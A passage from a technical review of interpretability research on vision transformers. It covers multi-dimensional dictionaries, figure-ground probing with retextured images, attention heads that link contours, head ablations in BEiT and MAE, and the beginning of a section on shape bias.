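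This could equally be a code for the orientation of a contour, which is vertical at the foot of an arch and horizontal at the top, or a code for parts of arches. Drawings of upside-down arches would help to separate the two, because their horizontal stretch is at the bottom. The researchers used similarly controlled stimuli to study lighting. They rendered twelve objects while moving the sun, and found one block that tracked brightness and another that tracked cast shadows on all twelve. They also predict that deeper layers contain blocks that combine a boundary's curvature with its position on the object, as neurons in area V4 of the visual cortex do.

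More general support comes from description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. Suppose a dictionary has 16 directions and two are active. There are 120 possible pairs, so identifying the active pair takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. If the directions form eight blocks of two and both active directions are in the same block, identifying that block takes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The full description length also includes the bits needed for the coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. For DINOv3, the version with perpendicular directions gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, while another version did best with one to three. The researchers note that the minima are shallow, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

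They also conclude that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions, even when each block has 16 available. That figure comes from the stable rank, which counts dimensions relative to the strongest one. By effective rank, which gives weaker dimensions more weight, the same kind of block used around ten dimensions, or about 60% to 66% of the 16.

Goodfire both developed the method and ran these evaluations, so tests by other groups would be valuable. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares block-sparse featurizers with SAEs, and it strengthens the comparison by training the SAEs on larger sets of activations. Because it studies models that control robots, it doesn't settle whether blocks describe curves or borders better than SAEs do.

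### Sums of mixtures

The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which Fel and colleagues proposed in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, replaces directions with landmarks. Each token is a sum of a few parts, and each part is a weighted average of landmarks from one group:

x = Σ over active groups ( Σ w(j) a(j) ), with w(j) ≥ 0 and Σ w(j) = 1 in each group

In an invented example, one group has landmarks for the left side (0, 0) and right side (4, 0) of an object, and another has landmarks for grey (0, 0) and orange (0, 2). Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first group give (1, 0), and equal weights in the second give (0, 1). The token is their sum, (1, 1). All the tokens made this way fill a rectangle, the Minkowski sum of the two line segments joining the landmarks in each group.

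The argument for the hypothesis starts from attention. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the layer adds these outputs together, which gives a sum of averages. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't cover the feedforward steps or the content already in the residual stream. The value vectors also change with every image, whereas the hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same across images.

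Fel and colleagues report three observations about DINOv2's output tokens, which they call preliminary. A straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. Ten landmarks per image reconstruct that image's tokens at least as accurately as the SAE does. The landmarks also form groups that are active together.

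None of these observations is specific to the hypothesis. Any curved set would explain the first observation, but a single sum of convex regions would not, because it is convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The hypothesis can explain this observation only because different tokens use different groups. The comparison with the SAE is also uneven, since the landmarks are fitted to each image separately while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

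Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer can't uniquely determine the landmarks. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

A set of landmarks for orientation would look much like a ring. Eight landmarks evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1 form an octagon, and the point halfway between two neighbours is 0.92 from the centre instead of 1. An experimenter could rotate a drawn curve and check whether the length of its component dips between landmarks, but a dip this small would be easy to miss.

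In DINOv2's dictionary, the directions for vertical and horizontal lines are nearly opposite. The model could represent line orientation as a ring, which repeats every 180 degrees and so places vertical and horizontal at opposite points, or as a single axis from vertical to horizontal. Diagonal lines would distinguish the two. On a ring, the two diagonals would have their own pair of opposite directions, at right angles to the first pair, whereas on a single axis both would fall in the middle.

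## Separating figure from background when texture is replaced

An outline between two regions usually belongs to only one of them, as the outline of a cat on a sofa belongs to the cat. Figure-ground organization is psychologists' term for assigning image regions to a foreground object or its background. Researchers can use it to study outlines without first deciding whether an SAE feature represents a border, a thin part or a strip of fur. They can fill both regions with arbitrary textures, so that geometry is the only clue to which one is the object, and check whether they can still distinguish the two using a network's tokens.

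### Four cues from shape

When a grey blob sits in the middle of a white page, most people see it as an object lying on the paper, because the white continues all the way around it. This cue is called surroundedness. Another cue is convexity: if a single line that bulges to the right divides the page, the left side looks like part of a ball, and the right side looks like a background that the ball partly covers.

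Two wavy lines are parallel when they stay the same distance apart, like the edges of a ribbon, and the strip between them tends to look like a figure. Symmetry has a similar effect. If several wavy lines run down a page and two neighbours mirror each other, like the sides of a vase, the column between them looks like an object and the irregular columns next to it look like gaps. Symmetry is a comparatively weak cue in human vision.

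### Training on photographs, testing on shapes

*Vision Transformers Learn Gestalt-Like Figure-Ground Cues from Natural Images* (2026), by a team from the University of Toronto and other institutions, looks for these cues in 25 pretrained models. The July 2026 revision, retitled *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, adds parallelism and a test on photographs with replaced textures. The models include ones trained with supervision, text supervision, masking and self-distillation. The researchers trained seven probes on each of the models' 444 layers, for a total of 3,108.

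The photographs come from MSRA-10K, a dataset in which each image shows one object against a background, with a mask that marks the object. Each probe is a logistic regression. It takes the token f(i,j) of the patch in row i and column j and estimates the probability that the patch belongs to the object:

p(i,j) = σ( w · f(i,j) + b(i,j) )

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The weights w are the same for every patch, but the offset b(i,j) depends on the patch's location, because photographers tend to put objects near the centre. Each offset starts at the log-odds of finding an object at its location. If the object covers a central patch in 80% of the training photographs, b starts at ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. If it covers a corner patch in 5% of them, b starts at about −2.9. With these offsets, a token that contributes w · f = 2 gets a probability of 0.97 at the centre and 0.28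 in the corner.

A baseline that uses only these location frequencies shows how well position alone can separate figure from background. The researchers also ran probes on networks with random weights. Other baselines pick the figure by each region's size or how central it is.

A probe trained on photographs could succeed by using fur, sky or a blurred background. The researchers therefore applied the trained probes, without retraining them, to images in which random textures or plain colours fill the object and the background. They also swapped the two fills, so that a probe that treated stripes as the sign of an object would be right with one arrangement and wrong with the other.

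A patch in the middle of a refilled region contains only its new texture, so nothing in it except its position indicates whether it belongs to the figure. If a probe can still classify the patch as figure or background, attention must have brought in information from elsewhere in the image. The test is therefore more relevant to whole outlines than the drawings of small curves inside single patches are.

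### Photographs with new textures

On ordinary photographs, the probes labelled up to 98.2% of patches correctly. The researchers also measured the probes' loss, which is high when a probe is confident and wrong, and compared it with the loss of the position baseline:

information gain explained = 1 − loss(probe) / loss(position)

For the large DeiT-III model, this gives 1 − 0.051/0.411 ≈ 0.876, so the tokens removed almost 88% of the uncertainty that position leaves.

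When the researchers replaced the textures, several models lost little or no accuracy, but most models trained on object recognition lost more. The object recognition group as a whole differed significantly from the masked models (p = 0.030) and the text-supervised ones (p = 0.020), but not from the self-distillation models (p = 0.242). The group had only six models, two from each of three families, and its weak results came from the two families other than DeiT-III. DeiT-III also learns from ImageNet labels, so learning from labels doesn't by itself make a model depend on texture. Some other part of the training recipe may matter more.

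High accuracy on the retextured photographs doesn't prove that the models use the shape of the outline. A rule based on region size alone labelled 94.4% of the patches correctly, better than nine of the 25 models, probably because the object in these photographs usually covers less than half of the image. Replacing the textures rules out an explanation based on fur or sky, but a model could still do very well by detecting which region is smaller.

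### Images with only one cue left

The researchers generated images in which a single cue identifies the figure. For surroundedness, the figure is a random shape with background on all sides. For convexity, a randomly rotated parabola divides the image, and the bulging side counts as the figure. The parallelism images contain stripes of constant width, and the symmetry images contain columns, some of them with mirrored sides. In the first version of the study, the figure covered exactly half of each image, so its size could not identify it.

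Surroundedness had the largest effect. In the first version, probes trained only on photographs labelled between 84.2% and 99.0% of patches correctly. Position accounts for little of the best result, since the probe for the large BEiT-3 model removed 93.4% of the position baseline's loss. The lowest reduction was 35.5%, for the base-sized FlexiViT. The revised version also reports a strong effect, on images where two rules based on centrality reached only 53.5% and 59.8%.

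For the other three cues, the revised version gives these accuracies in percent. The ranges run from the worst to the best of the 25 models, averaged over textured and coloured images:

| Cue | Probes trained on photographs | Best simple rule | Probes trained on the cue itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity | 55.5–73.0 | 55.0 | 87.9–97.7 |
| Parallelism | 49.8–65.2 | 62.7 | 78.4–91.8 |
| Symmetry | 50.1–56.7 | 52.3 | 60.7–81.8 |

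The researchers describe the effect of convexity as strong, but the median model reached only 63.2% accuracy. The effect was consistent, since every model did better than the rules based on position, size and centrality, but the probabilities were poor. A probe that answered 50% for every patch would have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and only the large BEiT-3 model did better, with 0.683. Fifteen models had a higher loss than the position baseline. The large DeiT-III model labelled 61.8% of patches correctly but had a loss of 1.413, so many of its mistakes were confident.

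The location offsets probably contribute to this because they come from photographs, where corners are nearly always background, whereas the convex side of a parabola can easily include a corner. The position baseline has a loss of about 1.0 on these images, which is also worse than answering 50% everywhere. The accuracies may therefore understate how much information about convexity the tokens contain.

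The result for parallelism was ambiguous. Only the large versions of DINOv2 and BEiT-3 beat the 62.7% that region size achieves on these images, both by less than three percentage points. Symmetry had no clear effect.

### What changes when probes train on the cue

The researchers trained the probes in the last column of the table on images with the cue and tested them on new images of the same kind. These probes' high scores for convexity and parallelism show that the tokens contain information about these properties. The probes trained on photographs test only whether the direction in activation space that separates cats from sofas also separates convex regions from concave ones.

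For the large DeiT-III model, a probe trained on convexity images reached 97.2%, compared with 61.8% for one trained on photographs, possibly because the model represents which way a nearby border bends without treating the bulging side as an object. A probe with 1,024 weights can find such a code if trained to. The direct probes are therefore good evidence that the models encode the shape, but weaker evidence that they organise scenes into figure and ground as people do.

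The symmetry scores also differ greatly between textured and coloured images. In the first version of the study, a direct probe on the large DINOv2 model reached 99.7% when plain colours filled the columns, but only 57.7% with textures. The best result with textures across all 25 models was 63.7%. The researchers suggest that texture interferes with the processing of borders. This is plausible because textures contain many edges of their own, which the network has to separate from the mirrored outline. They also note that a more powerful probe might find symmetry information that a linear one misses.

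### Which layers separate figure from ground

Early layers did well on photographs but fell to about chance on the controlled images. Photographs contain local hints, such as a blue patch that is likely to be sky, and using them requires little communication between tokens. On the images with replaced textures, middle layers did best. In the first version, the best layer was typically about 60% of the way through the network, around layer 14 of 24.

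The self-distillation models kept nearly all of this information up to the final layer, while models trained in other ways lost more of it. This fits the discovery of border concepts in DINOv2's output tokens. Comparing only the final layers would make the other models look less sensitive to shape than they are.

Training method is hard to separate from other differences between the models. They were trained on different datasets, and the BEiT and BEiT-3 checkpoints in the main comparison, which count as masked models, had additional training with image labels. Size also mattered, since across 12 pairs the large model usually did better than the base model from the same family on photographs, retextured photographs, surroundedness and parallelism, but the difference was not significant for convexity or symmetry.

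### Regions rather than borders

The researchers left out every patch that contained both figure and ground, because such a patch has no clear label. In the earlier example of a round cat in a 16 by 16 grid, that would remove about 40 of the 256 patches, the ones where a border detector should be active. The study therefore shows that the shape of an outline affects how a transformer represents the regions on either side of it, but not that the transformer has features for the outline itself.

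A vision transformer may not need boundary features to use surroundedness as a cue for separating figure from background. Patches with the same texture could attend to one another and pool their positions. A group with patches along the edges of the image would then count as background and a group without any as figure, and no token would need to represent the line between them. Convexity is harder to explain this way, because two regions of equal size can both reach the image edge and differ mainly in which way their shared border bends.

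A probe can decode information that a model doesn't use, and that may be the case here. The Toronto team argues that the next layer's queries and keys can read anything a linear probe can, but that doesn't mean they do. Interventions are more informative about whether a model uses the information, such as those on BEiT's attention heads in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026). The Toronto team also did not test people on the same images, so the resemblance to human vision is qualitative. The results don't imply that the models classify objects by shape, which is what shape-bias scores measure.

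### Illusory triangles and scrambled images

Similar signs of figure-ground organization had already appeared in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The Carnegie Mellon team worked mainly with a base-sized masked autoencoder (MAE). They used principal component analysis to reduce each patch's activations to one or three numbers, and coloured the image by those numbers instead of training probes.

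One of the pictures was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs, each missing a wedge, are placed so that the wedges form the corners of a triangle. People see the whole triangle although its sides aren't drawn. Activations in certain attention heads separated the triangle from its surroundings only when the wedges lined up. In a picture of a dotted curve, blank patches between the dots had activations similar to those of patches with a dot, which suggests that the tokens represented the curve as a unit.

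The team also tested convexity, using the first principal component, which was negative on objects and positive on backgrounds in natural images. When a convex region competed with a concave one, the component was negative on the convex region. Adding a margin around the picture reversed this assignment in one of three displays, so the surrounding layout also matters. The component also separated figure from ground in 1,495 labelled photographs. A convolutional network trained with MAE gave a similar result, so attention isn't necessary for this kind of organization.

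These observations are more suggestive than the probe results but less controlled. They come from a few drawings and selected attention heads. For the photographs, Li and colleagues describe no position baseline, although a component that only distinguished the centre of the image from its edges would partly separate objects from backgrounds. Li and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

Their second test, the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench (DiSRT), is quantitative. The model receives a photograph and two scrambled versions of it, which an optimisation procedure generates from noise to match the photograph's local patterns but not its layout. The image whose final features differ most, on average, from those of the other two counts as the model's choice. Suppose the scrambled images have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, and of 0.6 and 0.5 with the photograph.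 Taking distance as 1 minus similarity, the photograph's average distance is (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, while the scrambled images have 0.25 and 0.30, so the model correctly picks the photograph. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

The researchers gave the same task to 32 people, who saw each set of images for 0.8 seconds. Most supervised models did worse than people, while MAE and CLIP models did much better than the supervised ones and in some cases better than people. Additional training on classification lowered the scores of both. In supervised transformers, attention heads in early layers scored almost 100%, and scores fell in later layers. The Toronto study's probes also recovered more information from the intermediate layers of such models than from the end. Both studies suggest that models trained on classification represent spatial organization internally but lose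 part of it before the output.

DiSRT measures sensitivity to layout in general, which includes much more than outlines. Scrambling also makes objects unrecognisable, so a model could pick the photograph because it contains a dog. To save time, the team stopped the optimisation after 10 steps instead of 100, so the two scrambled images may share leftover noise that makes them resemble each other. Li and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't directly test the laws of grouping, only an ability those laws require.

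*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, a follow-up by Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), gives more direct evidence that training images matter. The researchers took two copies of one MAE checkpoint and trained one further on 100,000 natural images and the other on texforms, versions of the same images that keep much of the local texture but break up the objects. They hid the gaps between the corner pieces of Kanizsa squares, whose sides were straight, convex or concave, and had both models fill them in. The model trained further on natural images averaged 0.52 and the texform model 0.26 on a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reconstructed edges matched the expected outline.

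Because only the images differed between conditions, the result is good evidence that coherent objects in the training data help a model complete outlines. However, each condition had only one training run, and the starting checkpoint had already learned from natural images. The researchers also caution that completing a convex or concave outline does not show which side the model treats as the figure.

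## Attention heads that link and complete contours

If a vision transformer represents a contour as one line, some of its attention heads must carry contour information between patches. Two 2026 studies looked for such heads. One scored every head by how strongly it links patches along an unbroken outline. The other identified particular heads in the masked model BEiT as responsible for whether it fills in a notch.

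### Which patches belong together

Object binding means joining separate features into one object. A representation could contain "blue", "red", "circle" and "square" without recording which shape is blue. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use the term "binding information" for the information in a representation about which features belong to the same object. In a vision transformer, this includes which patches show the same object.

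Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide from two patch tokens, x and y, whether the patches belong to one object. A linear probe, which adds up a score for each token, is poorly suited to this. Imagine a direction with the value +1 on patches of one cat and −1 on patches of another. Two patches of the same cat add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different cats add up to 0, so no single threshold separates the two cases. Multiplying works, because the product is +1 for the same cat and −1 for different cats. The best probe was quadratic, meaning that it uses such products:

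p(same object) = σ( xᵀWy + b )

The matrix W determines which entries of the two tokens the probe multiplies. Attention also compares tokens by multiplying their queries and keys, so a head could in principle use the same information.

On photographs from ADE20K, always answering "different object" is correct for 72.6% of patch pairs. The quadratic probe reached 90.2% accuracy for the large DINOv2 model, 84.2% for a supervised model, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. The quadratic probe also did better than probes that first assigned each patch to a category, so the signal doesn't only reflect what kind of object a patch shows.

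Li, Salehi and colleagues then took the part of DINOv2's tokens that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of each image. They retrained the segmentation heads on the altered tokens. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories, and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. The researchers don't claim this establishes a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

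The average accuracy hides weaker results for distant patches, because two random patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore grouped the pairs by distance. For the largest objects in DINOv3, the probe's probability for "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches up to three patch widths apart to 0.50 for the most distant ones. Passing information from neighbour to neighbour could produce this decline, but so could the tendency of neighbouring tokens to resemble each other, and Singal doesn't isolate the cause.

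### Continuity without similarity or proximity

Patches of one object tend to look alike and lie close together, which psychologists call similarity and proximity. A third principle, continuity, is that elements forming a continuous curve tend to belong together. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) separates continuity from the other two using images of two identical blobs in one colour on a plain background. The blobs are between 5 and 12 pixels apart, less than the width of a patch. Colour can't distinguish them, and a patch on one blob may be closer to the other blob than to the far side of its own. A second dataset contains pairs of open curves.

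The researchers used two control conditions that break up each object's outline but keep its pixels and overall position. In one, they rotated every patch containing part of an object by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, they shuffled each object's patches among the positions the object occupies.

The researchers used the quadratic probe on seven base-sized models. The table gives the highest accuracy over all layers, in percent. For the scrambled images, it gives the higher of the two control scores.

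| Model (patch size) | Blobs | Scrambled blobs | Curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (16) | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| DINOv2 (14) | 98.7 | 87.2 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| MAE (16) | 99.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 79.2 |
| Supervised (16) | 95.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Supervised (32) | 95.5 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| CLIP (16) | 91.3 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 |
| CLIP (32) | 90.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

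Breaking up the outlines lowered probe accuracy by 6.1 to 11.9 percentage points for blobs and 9.4 to 16.6 for curves. The drop may be smaller for blobs because their interior patches are a plain colour and look the same after rotation or shuffling. Accuracy on scrambled images was still far above the 50.1% a probe would get by always giving the more common answer. Continuity therefore adds to other cues, probably mainly proximity.

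According to the main text, the researchers trained the probes on intact objects and tested them on both intact and scrambled ones. If so, part of the drop could come from the scrambled images being unfamiliar, since scrambling also creates abrupt breaks at the patch borders. An appendix mentions separate probes for scrambled images, which would largely remove this concern.

### Scoring a head for continuity

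To find the heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori used images with a single blob. They picked a patch on its outline and moved the contents of that patch in small steps, so that the piece of outline inside it slid into line with its neighbours and out again. At each displacement t, they recorded the highest attention weight from the neighbouring outline patches to the moving one. They repeated the measurement with the patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees and divided the first result by the second:

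S(t) = attention to the patch / attention to the rotated patch, with a minimum of 1

Tartaglini and Lepori call S(t) the continuity sensitivity index and average it over the patches along the outline. If a head gives the aligned patch a weight of 0.40 and the rotated patch 0.05, S(0) is 0.40/0.05 = 8. Plotting S(t) against displacement gives a tuning curve for a relation between patches. For the highest-scoring heads, the curve peaks where the outline is unbroken and falls off on both sides. They call these Gestalt continuity heads, after Gestalt psychology, which described continuity and similar principles.

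All seven models have such heads, mostly in the first four of their 12 layers (layers 0 to 3). They are concentrated in layers 1 and 2 of the supervised models and in layer 2 of DINO, and they extend to layers 4 and 5 in DINOv2 and MAE. The CLIP model with 16-pixel patches has them before layer 4, and the one with 32-pixel patches also has some later. In two untrained networks, every head outside layer 0 scored exactly 1. High scores after layer 0 therefore result from training, but high scores in layer 0 may only reflect similar pixels.

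Tartaglini and Lepori also calculated the scores for open curves and for objects in ImageNet photographs. The scores were fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets. But in the photographs, rotating a patch also disrupts the direction of fur, shading and any stripes, so a high score there might not come from the object's outline.

Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't measure how much attention a head gives to contours. Weights of 0.008 and 0.001 also give S(0) = 8, but a head that copies so little from the neighbouring patch can hardly affect the token. The experiment also doesn't distinguish lines that continue smoothly from lines that only touch, because sliding or rotating the patch usually moves the end of its line away from the neighbour's line. A control could keep the two ends together but bend the line sharply where they meet. If the attention stayed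 high, the head would be matching where lines cross the patch border, with no preference for smooth curves.

### One curve across several patches

An invented curve shows how such a head could work. A line leaves patch A through its right edge, five pixels from the top. It continues from that point into patch B, to the right of A, and leaves through B's top edge into patch C.

The head computes a query from A that depends on where the line leaves the patch, and a key from B that depends on where a line enters. Position information in the query and key limits the match to the patch on the right. If A's query scores 4 with B's key, 1 with A's own key and 0 with the key of each of three plain patches, the softmax gives B a weight of about 0.9. The head adds B's value vector, multiplied by this weight, to token A, along with small contributions from the other patches. Token A now contains information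 from B, perhaps that the line bends upwards.

Rotating patch B so that its line no longer meets A's might lower the score from 4 to 1. The weight on B would then be 0.32, and the continuity index would be 0.90/0.32 ≈ 2.8.

If token A attends to token B while B attends to token C in the same layer, A can receive information about C by attending to B again in the next layer. If each head reaches only the adjacent patch, information travels one patch per layer, so four layers could connect pieces of an outline that are four patches apart. Heads that attend further along the outline would connect them in fewer layers.

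Tartaglini and Lepori measured only the attention weights in this chain, not the value vectors, so it is unclear what the heads copy. They might copy the direction of the line, or a marker that all patches on the same outline come to share. The marker would be more directly useful to a probe that must decide which patches belong together.

### Removing the continuity heads

If the heads help to bind patches, removing them should hurt the probe more on intact objects than on scrambled ones, where they have no outline to follow. For each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori took the five heads with the highest continuity scores in the layers leading up to it. They replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages, a method known as mean ablation, which removes whatever depends on the particular image. They then calculated:

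selectivity = drop in accuracy on intact objects − drop in accuracy on scrambled objects

If accuracy falls from 95% to 88% on intact objects and from 85% to 83% on scrambled ones, selectivity is 7 − 2 = 5 points. In every model, the researchers found a layer where the ablation reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact objects than on scrambled ones. They report the sizes of the drops only in charts.

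Ablating heads unrelated to continuity could still produce some selectivity, because accuracy starts higher on intact objects and can drop more. For example, if a probe scored 99% on intact objects and 87% on scrambled ones, and lost a tenth of its accuracy above chance in both cases, it would lose about 4.9 and 3.7 points, which gives a selectivity of 1.2. The researchers therefore also ablated 20 random sets of heads per layer, each with the same number of heads from each earlier layer as the continuity set.

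The continuity heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer of each model. This is an easy test to pass because the charts show only the middle half of the random results. If the layers were independent, a random set would exceed the upper end of that range in at least one of 12 layers about 97% of the time (1 − 0.75¹²). However, the random sets may include other continuity heads, which would make the comparison stricter. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results positive but somewhat preliminary.

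The ablation is still better evidence than the attention weights alone, because it tests what happens when the heads' output is missing. But it only measures the accuracy of a probe. The result suggests that continuity heads help produce information about which patches belong together, but it doesn't show whether the model needs that information for any task.

### A notch that BEiT fills in

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* examines how BEiT fills in a hidden part of a shape. Arnold and Gröbner drew 10,000 black darts, four-sided shapes like an arrowhead with a notch at the back, in varying positions, sizes, angles and orientations. They hid the patches covering the notch and had BEiT predict them. BEiT can fill the notch with black to form a triangle (the convex completion) or leave it white (the concave completion).

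BEiT predicts codes from a finite codebook, so the experimenters can treat the completion as a choice between black and white codes. They report that BEiT reliably favours the convex completion but don't say for what share of the darts it does so.

They used logit attribution to divide this preference among the model's components. Since the residual stream is a sum, the final token's score for any code is also a sum, leaving normalisation aside. For a head with output o, the share is:

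vote = o · (c_black − c_white)

where c_black and c_white are the directions for the two sets of codes. A positive vote favours the convex completion. With votes of +0.1, +0.9 and −0.6 from three heads, the total is +0.4, so the model fills in the notch even though one head votes against it.

In BEiT, the median total stayed near zero until the last layer, where it clearly favoured the convex completion but also varied much more from dart to dart. Arnold and Gröbner singled out two heads. Head 9 in layer 0 (L0H9) made a small but consistent contribution towards the convex completion, which they interpret as a seed that gives this completion an early advantage. Head 6 in layer 9 contributed towards the concave completion, as part of a stronger conflict among the later heads.

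### Turning one head down

To test this, they multiplied the output of L0H9 by a factor α. They tried several heads, with α ranging from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1. An α of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the head, and negative values reverse its output. They compared BEiT's predicted probabilities with ideal versions of both completions using Jensen-Shannon similarity, a measure of how alike two probability distributions are. Lowering α for L0H9 from 1.0 to 0.3 shifted the predictions from favoring the convex completion to favoring the concave one, and the notch reappeared in an example reconstruction.

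L0H9's direct vote is too small to explain this. In the example with three heads, scaling the first vote from +0.1 to +0.03 lowers the total only from +0.40 to +0.33. The decision can change only if later heads respond differently when they receive less input from L0H9. Scaling captures these indirect effects, which logit attribution leaves out.

The intervention is good evidence that BEiT's completion of these darts depends on L0H9, but not that the head represents convexity. The hidden patches all start from the same learned mask vector, so their queries in layer 0 can depend only on position, and the head can at most bring in content from visible patches. For example, L0H9 might copy the colour of nearby patches into the gap. That would favour black in a notch with black on two sides, and turning the head down would leave more white.

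The design can't rule this out, because the convex completion is always black. Repeating the experiment with white darts on black would show whether the effect follows the shape or the colour. A second control could hide part of a convex shape, such as the middle of a disc. If turning down L0H9 also left a white hole there, the head would contribute to filling gaps in general. Arnold and Gröbner don't report these tests, or how much scaling other heads by the same factor changed the predictions.

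They write that the convexity preference has come to dominate visible evidence. But the amount of visible evidence depends on the mask. BEiT can hide only whole patches, and a patch on the side of the notch contains both black and white. If the mask covers such patches, it also hides the notch's outline. The description omits how the researchers treated these patches.

### Many heads for one missing segment

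Contour completion seems to be distributed differently in a masked autoencoder (MAE). Li, Lin and colleagues, who also ran the Kanizsa square experiments in the previous section, hid one segment of a broken line and studied the 128 attention heads in MAE's decoder, which fills in missing patches. They used activation patching between images with aligned and disrupted contours to rank the heads, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero on 40 new images.

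With all heads intact, the mean squared error of the filled-in segment, multiplied by 1,000, was 56.0. Removing the top head raised it to 60.4, and removing the top 32 raised it to 80.7. Disrupting the contour in the input, with all heads intact, raised it to 81.7. The increase from removing one head was therefore about 17% as large as the increase from disrupting the contour, and the increase from removing 32 heads was about 96% as large.

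Ranking the heads on one set of images and testing them on another protects against choosing heads by luck. But 32 heads are a quarter of the decoder's heads, and the researchers don't describe removing random heads for comparison in this experiment. They caution that removing the heads may damage reconstruction in general.

The heads that mattered most also varied between tasks. None of the top 16 for filling in the line was among the top 16 for accurately placing the sides of curved Kanizsa squares. Two random sets of 16 out of 128 heads would share two on average, so this result is no evidence of a common group of contour heads. It is compatible with the continuity heads' consistent scores because those scores measure a simpler property and come from encoders.

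In another experiment, the researchers rotated five more distant segments while keeping the two next to the gap fixed. In their examples, this changed the contrast and structure of the filled-in segment, so completion can depend on distant parts of a contour as well as the pieces next to the gap. The chain of adjacent patches described above could carry this information, as could a head that attends across the whole image.

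### From drawings to photographs

In a drawing of a plain blob, an edge that continues into the next patch is nearly always part of the blob's outline. In a photograph of a tabby cat partly hidden by a sofa, hairs and stripes also cross patch borders, and part of the cat's outline is missing. A continuity head might follow a stripe as readily as the edge of an ear. Tartaglini and Lepori leave open how much continuity contributes when other cues are available, as in photographs.

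MAE had the highest accuracy of all seven models on intact blobs, 99.0%, but on photographs Li, Salehi and colleagues found it only 3.7 points above the baseline. The photograph study used a larger MAE model, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model's success at binding drawn shapes is a poor guide to how easily a probe can read binding from its tokens in natural scenes.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) looks for heads that separate objects in photographs. The researchers compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, such as two zebras, matching the pairs by distance and direction. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. Guessing gives 0.5. In DINOv2, token similarity gave 0.56, while attention weights in a selected head gave 0.80. For MAE, the figures were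 0.62 and 0.81, so its attention separates objects well even though probes on its tokens have done poorly.

The DINOv2 head that the team studied most closely is in layer 10 of 12, much later than most continuity heads. In this head, patches of one person tend to attend to a common region of the image, even when one patch shows the person's head and another the torso. Part of each query specifies roughly where that region is. In 215 photographs, the researchers copied this part of the query from a patch on person B to a patch on person A, and the attention moved from A towards B. An equally large random change to the query left the attention mostly where it was.

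This is stronger evidence about one head in photographs than either contour study provides, but it doesn't involve contours. Patches could attend to a common region without any head following the outline between them. The edit changed where one head attends but not which person the rest of the network assigns the patch to, since later heads still favoured person A. The early continuity heads might supply information that this later head uses, but none of these studies tests the connection.

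### Why an SAE would not reveal such a head

An SAE trained on the residual stream receives one token at a time, while a continuity head responds to a relation between two tokens. Suppose the line in patch A leaves either high or low on the right edge, the line in patch B enters either high or low on the left edge, and all four combinations are equally common. Before attention, the SAE might have features for "leaves high", "leaves low", "enters high" and "enters low". Each is active equally often when the line is continuous and when it is broken, so no feature of either token distinguishes the two cases.

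The head's query and key weights encode the rule that "leaves high" goes with "enters high". After the head has acted, token A may differ between the two cases, and an SAE on a later layer could learn a feature for "the line continues to the right". That feature would be a useful clue, but it wouldn't show that the information came from patch B or which head moved it, because the SAE's input is only the summed result.

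The two methods could be combined. If d₁ is the SAE direction for "leaves high" and d₂ the one for "enters high", their contribution to a head's attention score, leaving out normalisation, is:

(W_Q d₁) · (W_K d₂) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that turn tokens into queries and keys. A continuity head should give high values for pairs of features that meet at the patch border and low values for pairs that don't. The calculation needs no images, so it would also provide a check on heads that researchers have found with drawn blobs.

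## Recognising objects by contour, shape and texture

A transformer may contain contour features that contribute little to naming the object in an image. In behavioural tests, experimenters change an image and record which object the model names, rather than examining its features. Four such tests are relevant to contours. Experimenters give an object the wrong texture, remove one kind of information, rearrange an object's pieces, or break its outline into fragments.

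### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to make pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. A model that answers "cat" has used the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has used the texture. The test has 16 everyday classes. Its score, the shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

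People nearly always classify by shape, while the convolutional network ResNet-50 classifies by texture in 70% to 80% of trials. These results led to the widely repeated claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

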